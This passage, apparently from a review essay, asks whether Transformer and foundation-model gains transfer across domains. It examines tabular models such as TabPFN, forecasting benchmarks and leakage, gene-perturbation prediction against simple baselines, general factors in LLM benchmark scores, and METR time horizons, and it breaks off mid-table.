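Hollmann, Müller and colleagues (2025) kept the Transformer but changed its training data. In *Accurate predictions on small data with a tabular foundation model*, they trained their model, TabPFN, on about 100 million artificial tables. To make each table, a program draws a random diagram of causes and effects and assigns a random function to each arrow, such as a small neural network or a decision tree. It passes random numbers through the diagram from the top, then records the values at some points as columns and the value at another as the outcome. The Transformer learns to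 predict outcomes that the program has hidden.

A user gives TabPFN the rows of a real table that have known outcomes, along with the rows to predict. It predicts without adjusting any weights, much as a language model can follow worked examples in a prompt. Its attention also suits tables. Each position represents one or two cells and attends first to the other cells in its row, then to the same columns in other rows, so the order of rows and columns does not matter.

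This training addresses the weaknesses that Grinsztajn and colleagues had found. Decision trees inside the diagrams produce sudden jumps, and parts of a diagram unconnected to the outcome produce irrelevant columns. Hollmann and colleagues therefore built in knowledge about tables, mostly through the artificial data.

On classification datasets with up to 10,000 rows and 500 columns, TabPFN scored 0.939 and CatBoost 0.752 with default settings, and 0.952 and 0.822 with tuning. These scores run from 0 for the worst method on a dataset to 1 for the best, so they make small differences in accuracy look large. TabPFN took 2.8 seconds on average and beat rivals that had been tuned for four hours. It also won on the benchmark on which tree-based methods had done best in 2022. The developers expected tree-based methods to remain better on larger tables and on numerical outcomes that change very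 abruptly.

TabPFN's success shows that Transformers can work well on small tables. But its developers changed the training data, the attention and the form of the problem at the same time, so we cannot tell how much each change contributed. A cleaner test is to train different architectures on the same artificial tables. *Adapting Linear-Time Architectures for Tabular In-Context Learning* (2026) does this for designs that scale better to long inputs than ordinary attention. These designs did worse than the leading models, but they were trained on simpler artificial data and on 6.4 billion rows, compared with an estimated 40 to 100 billion or more for the leading models. The paper attributes part of the gap to these differences.

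Some improvements from language models do help here. *TabICLv2*, which describes a rival to TabPFN, lists replacing AdamW with the optimiser Muon among the changes behind the model's gains. It also credits a new "scalable softmax" in attention, which helps with larger tables. A change with a similar name and purpose, SSMax, made Zhao and colleagues' language models less accurate. The formulas may differ, but the contrast suggests that researchers have to test such a change in each field.

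### Where trees still win

Erickson, Purucker and colleagues (2025) built TabArena, the main public benchmark, by checking 1,053 datasets by hand and keeping 51. They tried up to 200 random settings for each of 16 models and measured the effect of ensembling, which combines the predictions of several versions of one model. CatBoost ranked first when each model used only its single best settings, but TabM, a neural network without pretraining, ranked first with ensembling. Part of neural networks' deficit in 2022 therefore came from how researchers trained and combined them. TabPFN won by a large margin on the 33 smaller datasets it could handle. Combining all the model types worked better than any single type, which gives practitioners a reason to keep trees even when they do not rank first.

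TabArena assigns rows to training and testing at random. But a hospital may want predictions from a model trained only on other hospitals' data, or a bank may want to predict next year's fraud. A successor benchmark, BeyondArena, includes such cases. *Beyond IID* (2026) reports results for 11 models on BeyondArena's 142 datasets. Pretrained table models were significantly better than all others on 50% of the datasets and matched the best rival on another 20%. They used default settings, while the traditional models were tuned and ensembled. Of the dataset properties examined, only two significantly predicted a poor rank: more than 100,000 training rows, and test cases from groups absent from training, such as a new hospital.

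The third version of TabPFN accepts up to a million rows, and *TabPFN-3* (2026) reports that it beat every other model on TabArena, including tuned ones. But on the 22 BeyondArena datasets with more than 100,000 rows, it fell far behind the traditional methods.

Developers of TabPFN, TabICL and the neural network RealMLP helped create these benchmarks, so the benchmarks are not fully independent. *Established machine learning matches tabular foundation models in clinical predictions* (Shaktah, Gustav and colleagues, 2026) independently tested TabPFN 2.5 on 12 medical tasks. TabPFN did better than the best established model on two tasks and worse on ten. Most differences were within 0.02 on a scale where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect, and TabPFN typically took 5.5 times as long. However, the comparison favours the established models, because the researchers chose the best of 12 for each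 task based on its result on that task. One cohort also had nearly 140,000 patients, more than the 100,000 rows that TabPFN 2.5 supports.

*Tabular Foundation Models Are Effectively Shallow* (2026) reports that TabPFN-3 scored higher than XGBoost on a diabetes dataset (0.842 versus 0.828) but lower on the MIMIC hospital records (0.792 versus 0.819).

The newest version, TabPFN-3.5, came out in September 2026. Its developer, Prior Labs, reports in *TabPFN-3.5* (2026) that it ranks first overall on both TabArena and BeyondArena. Tuned neural networks trained from scratch still do best on large tables, on new groups and on predictions of later cases, though below 100,000 rows TabPFN-3.5 matches them on new groups and later cases. The comparison is slightly uneven because, on some grouped datasets, Prior Labs gave its models the group identifier, which the benchmark normally removes.

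Prior Labs had adjusted the artificial data to include more grouped tables, wide tables and columns with many categories. It also made the model about four times as large, so better data alone doesn't explain the improvement. Still, improving the base model seems to help with related tasks. When Prior Labs put the new version into its system for linked tables, such as those in a company database, the system's rating rose by nearly 90 points, enough to win about 63% of comparisons with its predecessor.

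### Time series and one-layer forecasters

A time series is a sequence of measurements, such as hourly electricity use, and the task is to predict its next values. By 2022 researchers had designed many Transformers for long forecasts. Zeng, Chen and colleagues (2022), in *Are Transformers Effective for Time Series Forecasting?*, compared five of them with models that have a single layer. If x is the list of the last L values, the simplest model forecasts the next T values as

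x̂ = Wx

where W is a grid of T × L learned weights. A forecast of 96 hours from the previous 336 therefore needs 32,256 weights. One variant, NLinear, subtracts the latest value before multiplying and adds it back afterwards, so that the forecast adjusts when a series moves to a new level.

The table gives the mean squared error (lower is better) for 96-step forecasts. FEDformer was generally the most accurate of the five Transformers.

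| Data | One-layer model | FEDformer | Repeating the last value |
|---|---|---|---|
| Electricity use | 0.140 | 0.193 | 1.588 |
| Road traffic | 0.410 | 0.587 | 2.723 |
| Weather | 0.176 | 0.217 | 0.259 |
| Exchange rates | 0.082 | 0.148 | 0.081 |

Repeating the last value predicted exchange rates better than every Transformer tested. Zeng and colleagues suggest that the Transformers had fitted sudden, meaningless changes in the training data. FEDformer did almost as well as the one-layer model on one set of temperatures from electrical equipment, and Zeng and colleagues attribute this to FEDformer's use of classical frequency analysis.

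Their main explanation is that a Transformer loses some information about order, even with position vectors. They argue that this matters less in language, where a sentence keeps much of its meaning if a few words change places. But word order often changes what a sentence means, and Transformers learn how from enough text. The nine datasets had only 966 to about 70,000 time steps each, so a shortage of data could explain the result just as well.

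Zeng and colleagues also explain why the Transformers had looked good in earlier papers. The models they were compared with predicted one step at a time and fed each prediction back in, so errors accumulated. Most of the Transformers predicted the whole period at once, as the one-layer models also do. As with the outdated ResNets in computer vision, researchers had credited the architecture with a gain that had another cause, in this case the way the predictions were made.

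### Pretrained forecasters and the problem of leakage

Newer forecasting models train on large collections of series from many fields and can predict new series without further training. *LiveHouse-TS* (2026) explains that they differ in how they present numbers to a Transformer. Amazon's Chronos rescales each series, rounds the values to a fixed set of levels, and uses these levels as tokens. If the values are 20, 30 and 25, dividing by their average gives 0.8, 1.2 and 1.0, and each result falls into a numbered bin. Google's TimesFM groups consecutive values into patches, as the Vision Transformer does with pixels.

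The first independent tests of pretrained forecasting models gave poor results. In *Specialized Foundation Models Struggle to Beat Supervised Baselines*, Xu and colleagues (2024) took a classical method that predicts each value as a weighted sum of earlier ones, extended it to use values from further back than usual, and fitted it on a graphics processor. It forecast better than all the pretrained models with public weights, and the whole procedure was 3.5 times as fast as fine-tuning any of them once.

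The review *From Vector Autoregressions to AI-based Time Series Forecasting* (2026) finds that leading pretrained models now often beat tuned statistical methods and many specialised deep networks on GIFT-Eval, a benchmark of time series from many fields. It recommends trying a pretrained model before building one for a particular task. Its main caveat is that a model's score is inflated if its training data included the test series or closely related ones.

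Removing duplicates does not prevent all leakage between training and test data. *Rethinking Evaluation in the Era of Time Series Foundation Models* (2025) distinguishes direct leakage, where a public dataset is in both the training and the test data, from indirect leakage, where different series in the two share a cause. For example, a model trained on data showing how COVID-19 affected the French stock market in March 2020 can roughly predict how the German market moved that month.

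Testing on later data prevents both kinds. Even then, a model may have trained on earlier years of the same series, and *A Later Test Set Is Not a New Domain* (2026) finds that this overlap still affects the results. This familiarity may be useful to a power company whose region is in the training data, but a good score there does not prove that the model can forecast unfamiliar data.

The strictest tests require a forecast before the outcome exists. *Zero-shot time-series foundation models against the Khepri v1.5 baselines* (2026) describes one such test, Impermanent, in which four pretrained models forecast activity on the programming site GitHub. The same preregistered study also keeps a running log of four-day forecasts for the carbon intensity of Nordic electricity. A program issues each forecast while most of the four days are still to come.

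Researchers could test whether architecture or data held the early Transformers back by training a Transformer and a one-layer model on the same large collection of time series and comparing both on future data. If only the Transformer improved with more series, the early models probably lacked data. A result from Prior Labs suggests that the data need not consist mainly of real time series. The general TabPFN-3.5, with no fine-tuning on time series, beat the company's earlier forecasting version on the fev-bench benchmark. The improvement could come from skill transfer from tables to forecasting or from the model's larger size.

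### Genes and single cells

AlphaFold 2 succeeded in biology with a heavily adapted Transformer, but results from less specialised models are weaker. Xu and colleagues also tested pretrained models for DNA sequences and satellite images. In both fields, tuned networks trained only on the task at hand did as well. For satellite images, changing the size and spacing of the filters in an ordinary convolutional network was enough. With less labelled data, two of the three pretrained DNA models overtook the networks trained from scratch, and the model that had been the worst of the three with full data became the best. Pretraining therefore helped mainly where labels were scarce.

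The most disputed case is predicting the effects of gene perturbations. Biologists switch a gene off or turn it up and measure how the activity of the cell's other genes changes. They cannot test every pair of genes, so a model that predicted the results for untested pairs would save a lot of work. Developers have pretrained Transformers such as scGPT and Geneformer on data from tens of millions of cells, partly for this purpose.

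Ahlmann-Eltze, Huber and Anders (2025), in *Deep-learning-based gene perturbation effect prediction does not yet outperform simple linear baselines*, compared five such foundation models and two other deep networks with deliberately simple methods. None of the seven did better. *PerturbNet predicts single-cell responses to unseen chemical and genetic perturbations* gives the formula for their linear method:

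X ≈ GWPᵀ + b

Each row of G describes a gene whose activity biologists measure, each row of P describes a gene they perturb, W contains the learned weights, and b is a constant. For example, if a single number describes each gene and G = 2, W = 0.5, P = −1 and b = 7, the predicted activity is 2 × 0.5 × (−1) + 7 = 6.

Across ten datasets in *Systema*, even averages predicted the effects of perturbing genes about as well as the deep models scGPT, CPA and GEARS. For a pair of genes, one method averages the results of perturbing each one alone. If a third gene's activity is 12 after the first perturbation and 8 after the second, the prediction for both together is 10. Averages can perform this well when many perturbations change cells in similar ways, for example by putting them under stress. Working independently at Pfizer, Wong, Hill and Moccia (2025) found in *Simple controls exceed best deep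 learning algorithms and reveal foundation model effectiveness* that a simple method beat the best deep models.

Some early successes had again depended on comparisons with weak baselines. *Predicting transcriptional outcomes of novel multigene perturbations with GEARS*, the 2023 paper that introduced the GEARS model, included among its baselines a prediction that nothing changes, which is much easier to beat than the average of all perturbed cells.

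Defenders of the deep models reply that the choice of measure matters. A cautious guess can score well when the score is averaged over thousands of genes, but a drug developer may care about the few genes that respond strongly. The review *Representation learning of single-cell RNA-seq data* cites several newer benchmarks with measures on which foundation models do better, and concludes that "the jury is still out". Simple methods have continued to do well. In July 2026, *A Neural-Network-Free Calibration Matches or Beats Deep Single-Cell Perturbation Response Models* reported that one matched or beat deep models on four datasets for a related task, predicting how a new group of cells responds to a known stimulus.

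The pretraining data may be the problem. According to *In silico biological discovery with large perturbation models*, Geneformer and scGPT learned from unperturbed cells. Such data can show that two genes tend to be active together, but often not whether switching one off affects the other. The large perturbation model learned from the results of perturbation experiments instead.

Data of the right kind may still be too scarce. GEARS was trained on perturbation experiments but did no better than the averages in *Systema*. Its two main single-gene datasets each covered more than 170,000 cells, but only 1,543 and 1,092 different perturbations. The number of perturbations matters more than the number of cells for a model that must predict the effect of a new perturbation.

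Researchers could test this by training the same network and linear model on 1,000, 10,000 and 100,000 perturbations. If the network overtook the linear model as the number grew, that would mean it had lacked data. Otherwise, they would still need to rule out measurement noise before blaming the architecture. Repeating the same perturbation many times would show how closely any prediction could match a new measurement, and the simple methods may already be near that limit.

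## What correlations between benchmark scores show

Researchers test general-purpose language models on many of the same benchmarks, and a model that outscores others on one benchmark usually outscores them on the rest. This is direct evidence that performance on different tasks improves together, but skill transfer is only one of several possible causes.

Psychologists have argued about a similar pattern in people since 1904, when Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test tend to do well on others. He proposed a single "general intelligence" to explain it. *The Rise and Fall of G in AGI* (Krakauer, 2026) separates two claims in that dispute. The first is that a single number summarises most of the differences in test scores, which researchers can check with statistics. The second is that a single ability causes those differences, which correlations alone cannot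 establish.

### How to extract a general factor

Suppose four models take three tests and get these percentages. The last column comes from a calculation called principal component analysis.

| Model | Mathematics | Coding | Law | General score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 20 | 30 | 35 | −2.3 |
| B | 40 | 50 | 45 | −0.3 |
| C | 60 | 40 | 65 | +0.8 |
| D | 80 | 60 | 55 | +1.8 |

1. Put the tests on the same scale by subtracting each test's average and dividing by its standard deviation. Model A's 20% in mathematics becomes −1.34. Each test now has a variance of 1, so the three together have a variance of 3.
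2. Calculate the correlation between each pair of tests. Here it is 0.8 between mathematics and coding, 0.8 between mathematics and law, and 0.4 between coding and law.
3. Find the weights that give the weighted sum of the three scores the largest possible variance, with the squares of the weights adding up to 1. They are 0.64 for mathematics and 0.54 for each of the others.
4. Apply the weights to each model's rescaled scores. Model A's general score is (0.64 + 0.54 + 0.54) × (−1.34), or about −2.3.

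The general scores have a variance of 2.35, which is 78% of the total. The weighted sum that gives these scores is the first principal component. The second has the largest variance of any weighted sum uncorrelated with the first. In this example it accounts for another 20% of the variance. It has a positive weight on coding and a negative weight on law, so it separates models that are better at coding from those that are better at law.

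If every pair of K tests has correlation r, the first principal component accounts for (1 + (K − 1)r) / K of the variance. That is 82% for 12 tests that correlate at 0.8, and 8% for 12 uncorrelated tests. Reporting a large first component is therefore mostly another way of saying that the average correlation is high.

Even a table of random numbers has a largest component, so researchers use parallel analysis to check whether a component could be due to chance. They shuffle each column of the table separately, which destroys any relationship between the tests, then recalculate the components, and they repeat this thousands of times. They usually keep only the components that are larger than their counterparts in 95% of the shuffled tables.

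Factor analysis is a related method that gives each test its own error term, which can account for problems such as some models misreading that test's instructions. Kearns (2025), in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations*, explains that principal component analysis has no such term, so it treats a test's quirks as if they were part of an ability. Factor analysis models only the variance that the tests share, so a factor with 75% of the common variance may be weaker or stronger than a component with 75% of the total, and percentages from different studies are not directly comparable.

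### How strongly scores correlate

In the best-known study, the psychologists David Ilić and Gilles Gignac compared 591 models on 12 tests in 2024. Zhu's *One Capability or Many?* (2026) reports that the average correlation between tests was 0.73 and that a general factor correlated at about 0.6 with the number of weights in a model. Krakauer reports that this factor accounted for about 66% of the variance. Ilić and Gignac suggested calling the factor general achievement, because the tests mostly measured what models had learned and gave little evidence of an ability to solve new kinds of problem.

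*A Neuropsychologically Grounded Evaluation of LLM Cognitive Abilities* (Haznitrama, Ardi and Oh, 2026) reports a similar result from a newer and smaller dataset, which covers 156 models and 10 benchmarks. One factor accounted for 75% of the variance, and parallel analysis did not support any additional factors.

Epoch AI compared models' rankings, rather than their raw scores, on 17 benchmarks and found a median correlation of 0.73 between pairs. The median was 0.79 for benchmarks in the same category, such as two coding tests, and 0.68 for benchmarks in different categories. Models' rankings in mathematics therefore predict their rankings in coding nearly as well as another coding test would. Epoch AI's description of its methods instead counts 15 benchmarks and reverses the 0.79 and 0.68. The reversed order seems less plausible, because similar tests should correlate more strongly than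 dissimilar ones.

Some of these correlations come from as few as five models, and with that few, two unrelated tests have a rank correlation of at least 0.7 about 12% of the time. The median over many pairs is more reliable than any one pair, but it does not correct for large age differences between models. One benchmark covers models from GPT-2 XL (2019) to Claude Opus 4.5 (2025), and almost any test would rank those two the same way.

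In a separate analysis, Epoch AI applied principal component analysis to scores on benchmarks created since 2023. The first component explained about half the variance. It was close to a plain average of the scores, because its largest weights were all positive and fairly similar, ranging from 0.30 for graduate-level science questions to 0.19 for the hardest tier of the FrontierMath research mathematics problems.

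The second component was much smaller and borderline significant. It had positive weights on tasks in which a model operates a computer or does office work, and negative weights on video, visual puzzles and the hardest mathematics. Epoch AI calls it "Claudiness" because the five models that scored highest on it were all versions of Anthropic's Claude. The five lowest were all OpenAI models, with GPT-5 at the bottom.

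Most models lacked scores on some benchmarks, so Epoch AI estimated each missing score from the five most similar models. This assumes that models with similar scores on some benchmarks would also have similar scores on the others. If models had many separate abilities, this assumption would hide some of the evidence for them.

### The Epoch Capabilities Index

Epoch AI also publishes a single score for each model, the Epoch Capabilities Index. Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks*, describe the method, which doesn't require every model to take every test. It predicts a model's score on a benchmark as

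score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

where C is the model's capability, D is the benchmark's difficulty, and α is how sharply the benchmark separates weaker models from stronger ones. Suppose a benchmark has a difficulty of 2. With α = 1, models with capabilities of 1, 2 and 3 score 27%, 50% and 73%. With α = 3, they score 5%, 50% and 95%.

A program finds the values of C, D and α that best fit all the known scores. Ho and colleagues had 1,324 scores for 179 models on 38 benchmarks, about a fifth of all possible combinations. Because some models have scores on both old and newer benchmarks, the program can also compare models that have no benchmark in common. The scale has no natural zero or unit, so Ho and colleagues set the difficulty of WinoGrande, an old common-sense benchmark, to 0 and its α to 1. On this scale GPT-5 has a capability of 2.65, which is 150 in the units of the public index.

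The method assumes that one number can describe a model, so it would produce one for each model even if the abilities behind the scores were separate. The existence of the index is therefore not evidence of a general ability, though its accuracy in predicting individual scores is some evidence. On average, its predictions explained 81% of the variance on benchmarks with more than 40 scores and 71% on those with more than 25.

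On SWE-bench Verified, a software repair benchmark, Claude Sonnet 4.5 did better than expected from its overall capability, and Gemini 2.0 Flash did worse. On GeoBench, which uses images, Gemini models did better than expected and several Claude models did worse. Ho and colleagues treat this as weak evidence that Anthropic optimised more for code and Google DeepMind more for images. This pattern is consistent with the "Claudiness" component, but the two analyses are not independent because both use benchmark data that Epoch AI collected.

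Ho and colleagues also compared capability with time horizon, which is how long skilled humans take to do tasks that a model completes half the time. Capability explained 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the time horizon. A single benchmark typically explained 62%, where there were enough models to compare. Averaging over many tests therefore seems to capture something useful. But newer models have both higher capabilities and longer time horizons, so the two measures could agree this well mainly because both increase over time.

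The essay *General capability—and capabilities generally—have no good y-axis* compares the index to IQ and argues that neither can measure the size of a gap. On the index, a rise from 27% to 50% equals a rise from 50% to 73% because Ho and colleagues chose a symmetrical curve. Another curve could fit the scores equally well and make one step larger. This is a serious problem for judging whether progress is speeding up, but a smaller one for judging carry-over, which depends mainly on whether the same models lead on different tests.

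The essay's point about the choice of tests is more relevant here. Designers choose benchmarks on which current models score differently. A task on which every model scores zero adds nothing to any correlation, and people will probably stop running it. Yet it may be a task that general improvements have not carried over to. High correlations are therefore evidence about tasks that some models can already do. The careful version of the claim is also limited to such tasks.

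### Why correlations cannot choose between "deep" and "contingent"

Epoch AI finds support in the history of the field for two explanations of the correlations. The deep explanation is that one ability drives all the scores. Early language models support it, since they were trained on loosely filtered web text and overtook specialised systems on many language tasks at once. The contingent explanation is that developers invest in each ability separately, which fits AlphaGo, a system that could only play Go.

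Both readings predict high correlations between benchmarks. In the contingent reading these can come entirely from the passage of time. Suppose a mathematics score and a law score each equal the same time trend plus their own independent noise. If the trend has a variance of 4 and each noise term has a variance of 1, each score has a variance of 5. Only the trend is common to both, so their covariance is 4 and their correlation is

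4 / 5 = 0.8

In this example, scores in law and mathematics rise together only because developers buy new data for both every year. Across ten tests of this kind, the first component would account for 82% of the variance, more than in most of the studies above.

Subtracting the trend would reduce the correlation to zero, so researchers often adjust scores for release date. But in the deep reading, the trend is the growth of general ability as developers find better methods and use more computation. Adjusting for date would then remove most of the differences in the ability that researchers want to measure, so a large fall in the correlation after adjustment is compatible with both readings.

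Benchmark scores can remain correlated after researchers adjust for release date, even if no training in one subject helps another. Of two laboratories that release models in the same month, one may have ten times the budget and spend more on every subject, so its model will do better on every test. To adjust for this, a researcher would need to know each developer's spending on each subject, which developers do not publish.

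Krakauer cites a theory that falls between the two extremes. In 1916, the psychologist Godfrey Thomson proposed that tests correlate because they draw on overlapping sets of many small skills. Suppose there are 100 independent skills and each test uses 80 of them, chosen at random. Two tests will have about 64 skills in common, and if every skill counts equally, their scores will correlate at about 64/80, or 0.8. There is no general ability in this example, but practice on one test can still improve performance on another if it improves skills that both need. For language models, such skills might include following instructions, keeping track of a long text, and checking an answer before giving it.

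Epoch AI considers the Claudiness component a small piece of evidence for the contingent reading. Anthropic concentrated on coding and computer use, and its models did not become exceptional at advanced mathematics without similar investment there. The component shows that specialisation has some effect, but a deep ability could still account for half the variance, with each developer's priorities explaining a smaller part of the rest.

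### After adjusting for model size

Kearns analyzed how 4,395 open models from a public leaderboard scored on 19 parts of BIG-Bench Hard, a collection of short reasoning tests. The average correlation between tests was 0.64. Two tests that require remembering the properties of listed objects had a correlation of 0.93, but the correlation was only 0.11 between judging whether a sentence about sport is plausible and working out who is lying.

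Larger models tend to do better on all the tests, so Kearns fitted an S-shaped curve for each test to predict a model's score from its number of weights. Subtracting these predictions from the scores lowered the average correlation between tests from 0.64 to 0.48 and left a few pairs slightly negatively correlated. The largest component's share of the total variance fell from 62% to 49%.

Adjusting for model size therefore leaves three-quarters of the average correlation. The remainder is not necessarily general ability. Size explained between 12% and 52% of the variation in scores, depending on the test, and it is a poor measure of how well a model was made. A recent small model may have trained on far more and better data than an older one of the same size. Kearns did not adjust for release date or the amount of training data, though a later release or more data could raise many scores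 at once. Many of the models are also related, as the leaderboard contains only 64 distinct architectures.

A second result in the same thesis is less convincing. A standard factor analysis gave one dominant factor with 72% of the common variance. Kearns then built a statistical model that includes size as a cause of ability and transforms the scores to allow for the S-shaped curve. Its three largest factors had 41%, 36% and 14%. He concludes that the model removed a dominant factor that was largely a stand-in for size. But when he transformed the scores and left out size, the three largest factors had 41%, 37% and 14%. The transformation therefore broke up the dominant factor, and adding size barely changed how the variance was divided.

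### After adjusting for release date

Developers rarely publish the size of their leading models, so Zhu adjusted for release date instead. The data come from the 6 July 2026 leaderboard of Artificial Analysis, a company that tests models from all developers in the same way. Zhu used 12 benchmarks, four of which imitate paid work, such as professional assignments and customer service at a bank. The dataset has 421 configurations, each a model at a particular reasoning setting. The main results come from the 96 configurations that have scores on all 12 benchmarks.

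Every pair of benchmarks correlated positively, with an average rank correlation of 0.79. In a three-factor analysis, the first factor accounted for 74.5% of the common variance. Release date alone explained about half the variation in the models' scores on that factor.

Zhu then fitted a line to each benchmark's scores by release date, subtracted it and repeated the analysis. The first factor's share fell by 14.9 percentage points, to 59.6%, just short of the fall of at least 15 points that Zhu had predicted. The uncertainty is much larger than this shortfall, as the 95% interval runs from a rise of 5.3 points to a fall of 32.7. With only one row for each model, 89 in all, the share fell by 24.1 points from 90.2%.

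The dominant factor's share of the common variance before the adjustment for date also depends on how the researcher transforms the scores. A transformation similar to Kearns's raised it from 74.5% to 91.8%, although in Kearns's data the transformation broke up the dominant factor. Parallel analysis supported only one factor, both before and after the adjustment. Zhu extracted three because a single factor would account for 100% of the common variance by definition. The exact percentages therefore matter less than the finding that one factor remained dominant after the adjustment.

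Zhu also tested whether one number is enough to predict results on a benchmark left out of the analysis. Zhu predicted the scores on each of the four work benchmarks from the other 11 benchmarks, using either their average or three factors.

| What the prediction used | Variance explained on the held-out work benchmarks |
|---|---|
| Average of the other benchmarks | 77% |
| First of the three factors alone | 11% |
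| All three factors | 81% |

The first factor did badly by itself, so the factor with the largest share of the variance is not always the best single summary. The average did very well. Three factors did slightly better, by a margin unlikely to be due to chance, and also gave better predictions on seven of the eight other benchmarks. These results are for linear methods, which fitted best. With decision-tree methods, the average did better than the three factors.

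If all the benchmarks measured only one ability, extra factors should not help much. Zhu concludes that the benchmarks contain information that a single index misses. However, the average gives every benchmark the same weight, including the noisier ones. Three factors could do better partly by giving more weight to the more reliable benchmarks, even if there is no second ability. It would be fairer to compare them with a single index that uses the best possible weights.

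The test was also easier than predicting performance on an unfamiliar kind of work, because the 11 benchmarks used for each prediction always included the other three work benchmarks. The results show that buyers can learn a good deal about a model's score on one work benchmark from its scores on the others, but they don't show whether the model learned to do that work from training on something else.

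### Whether reasoning models split the general factor

A general factor could weaken over time if developers began to specialise. Krakauer looked for this by dividing models into four periods and analysing each period separately. All the models had taken the same four tests: general knowledge, school arithmetic, competition mathematics and short programming exercises.

| Release period | Models | Average correlation | First component's share |
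|---|---|---|---|
| February 2019 to February 2023 | 3 | 0.72 | 79% |
| March 2023 to March 2024 | 8 | 0.90 | 92% |
| April to September 2024 | 7 | 0.73 | 80% |
| From September 2024 | 4 | 0.43 | 64% |

The first component's share of the variance fell from 92% to 64% as reasoning models such as OpenAI's o1 and DeepSeek R1 arrived. Krakauer suggests ability was splitting into depth of search, which helps with hard mathematics, and breadth of recall.

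But the last group has only four models. With four models, the first component of four unrelated tests would explain roughly 60% of the variance on average by chance alone, so a share of 64% is little evidence that the tests are related. In an appendix, Krakauer acknowledges that parallel analysis is impossible with so few models and calls the two-factor result only descriptive.

The evidence for an earlier decline is somewhat better. With a fifth test, on graduate-level science, included, the first component accounted for 92% of the variance among seven models from the second period and 77% among seven from the third. Each group covers a short time, so a trend over time within it can explain little of the correlation. Krakauer attributes the fall to developers taking different approaches, such as mixtures of experts and special training for code. Reasoning models cannot have caused it, because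 the third period ended as they arrived.

The correlations could also have fallen because the models became more alike. Suppose each test score is general ability plus noise with a variance of 1. If general ability varies a lot between models, with a variance of 9, any two tests correlate at 9/10, or 0.9. If all developers catch up with the leaders and the variance in ability falls to 1, the tests correlate at 1/2, or 0.5. With four tests, the first component's share would fall from 92.5% to 62.5%, almost exactly the fall in Krakauer's table, even though the ability would be as general as before. Models in the third period did score much higher on average than those in the second, 80% compared with 59%, which left less room for them to differ.

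After subtracting the first component, Krakauer also found that seven of the ten pairs of tests were negatively correlated, with an average correlation of −0.24. Subtracting a component with nearly equal weights forces the remainders to add up to about zero, so some must be negative when others are positive. For five tests with similar variances, this alone gives an average correlation of about −0.25. The average is therefore no evidence for the trade-off Krakauer infers, in which models that gain in one area lose in another.

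The individual correlations may be more informative than that average. Competition mathematics and graduate science were still correlated (+0.59), as were school arithmetic and programming (+0.53). This suggests smaller groups of related abilities beneath the general factor, though only 19 models had scores on all five tests.

When Krakauer removed a straight-line time trend from the scores of those 19 models, the first component's share of the variance fell from 90% to 77%. All ten correlations stayed positive, with an average of 0.71, and parallel analysis found no second component. The three studies that adjusted for time or size used different models, tests and methods, and much of the correlation remained in each. A trend in time or size therefore doesn't fully explain the correlation, although larger budgets or overlapping skills could explain the rest.

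### A test that developers had not trained for

Epoch AI suggests checking whether scores on an unusual test, absent from the training data, correlate with general capability. If one ability drives performance on all tasks, generally strong models should do well on such a test. If developers have instead trained models for each skill separately, a model's general score should be a poor predictor of how it does on a skill it wasn't trained for.

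Outsiders cannot easily judge what counts as unusual, because they do not know what the models trained on. Well-known tests may also be a biased sample, because people pay more attention to a benchmark when the best models fail it. A researcher could reduce both problems by writing several tests in private, choosing them before seeing any results and publishing every outcome. All the models should come from the same few months, so that the time trend cannot produce the correlation. About 30 models would give a good chance of distinguishing a true correlation of 0.5 from zero.

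In a small trial, Haznitrama and colleagues gave ten models three tests from clinical psychology. In one, the model completes a grid of shapes by finding the pattern. In another, it searches boxes for hidden tokens without reopening those it has already ruled out. In the third, it sorts cards by a rule that changes without warning. The models' overall scores on these tests correlated at 0.86 with their averages on 11 standard benchmarks, which favours the deep reading. But their scores on the image version of the grid test correlated at only 0.09 with those averages.

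With ten models, a measured correlation of 0.09 is compatible with true values from about −0.6 to 0.7, so the grid result may be due to chance. It may also reflect the models' trouble with images, since they generally did better on the text versions of all three tests. The high overall correlation is not decisive either, because developers may well have trained on similar material. Psychologists have used grid and card-sorting tests for decades, and the image puzzles came from a public dataset.

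Even a well-run test of this kind could not distinguish a single ability from Thomson's overlapping skills, because both would let strong models do well on unfamiliar tasks. To find out which skills carry over to which tasks, researchers have to change the training and measure the effect, as they did with small models in the RL experiments.

Such experiments also measure the size of the benefit, which a correlation cannot show. If each new model gains 20 points in mathematics and one point in law, the two scores correlate perfectly, even though the mathematics score rises 20 times as fast.

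## How fast different kinds of task improve

Comparing progress on tasks as different as mathematics and driving requires a common scale. One such scale is the time horizon, the length of task, in skilled-human time, that a model completes half the time. METR, an organisation that tests how well AI systems work on their own, first measured it on software and research tasks, and found that it had doubled about every seven months since 2019. In July 2025 it extended the measurement to other kinds of task in METR's *How Does Time Horizon Vary Across Domains?*

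### Time horizons from published scores

METR relied almost entirely on existing test results for this study. It chose nine benchmarks that had public scores for many models and some estimate of how long the tasks take people. The study also covers Tesla's driving software, for which METR used a different method.

For the benchmarks, METR assumed that longer tasks are harder in a regular way. A model with horizon h completes a task that takes people time t with probability

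p = 1 / (1 + e^(−β log₂(h/t)))

When the task length t equals h, the probability of success is 50%. Each time the task length doubles, the odds of success fall by a factor of e^β. Multiple-choice tests need an extra term to account for lucky guesses.

If a benchmark has separate scores for easy, medium and hard questions, METR can estimate both h and β. Most benchmarks have only an overall score, which is not enough to estimate both, so METR assumed β was 0.6, the average for the software tasks. Suppose a benchmark's tasks all take people two minutes and a model completes 80% of them. The model's horizon is about 10 minutes if β is 0.6, but 4.5 minutes if β is 1.2 and 49 minutes if β is 0.3. A model that scores 50% has a horizon of two minutes whatever β is, so the method works best near that score.

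The human times are also rough estimates. Thomas Kwa of METR timed himself on 28 mathematics problems, and for programming contests he used the times he remembered from practising for job interviews. On some benchmarks, length barely affects difficulty. Gemini 1.5 Pro answered 82% of questions about videos shorter than two minutes and 67% about videos of 30 to 60 minutes, so METR left video out of its main comparison.

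### A delay or a slower rate

METR found horizons of 50 to 200 minutes or more in software, science questions and mathematics contests, and these doubled every two to six months. Horizons in visual computer use were 40 to 100 times shorter but grew at a similar rate. The horizon for Tesla's self-driving doubled only about every 20 months. Growth was not clearly slower than exponential in any domain.

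Computer use and driving therefore trail software in different ways. Suppose software has a horizon of 64 minutes, which doubles every four months, and another task has a horizon of one minute. The other task is six doublings behind, because 2⁶ = 64. If its horizon also doubles every four months, it stays 6 × 4 = 24 months behind. If its horizon doubles every 20 months, it falls further behind over time.

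| Months from now | Software | Other task, doubling every 4 months | Other task, doubling every 20 months |
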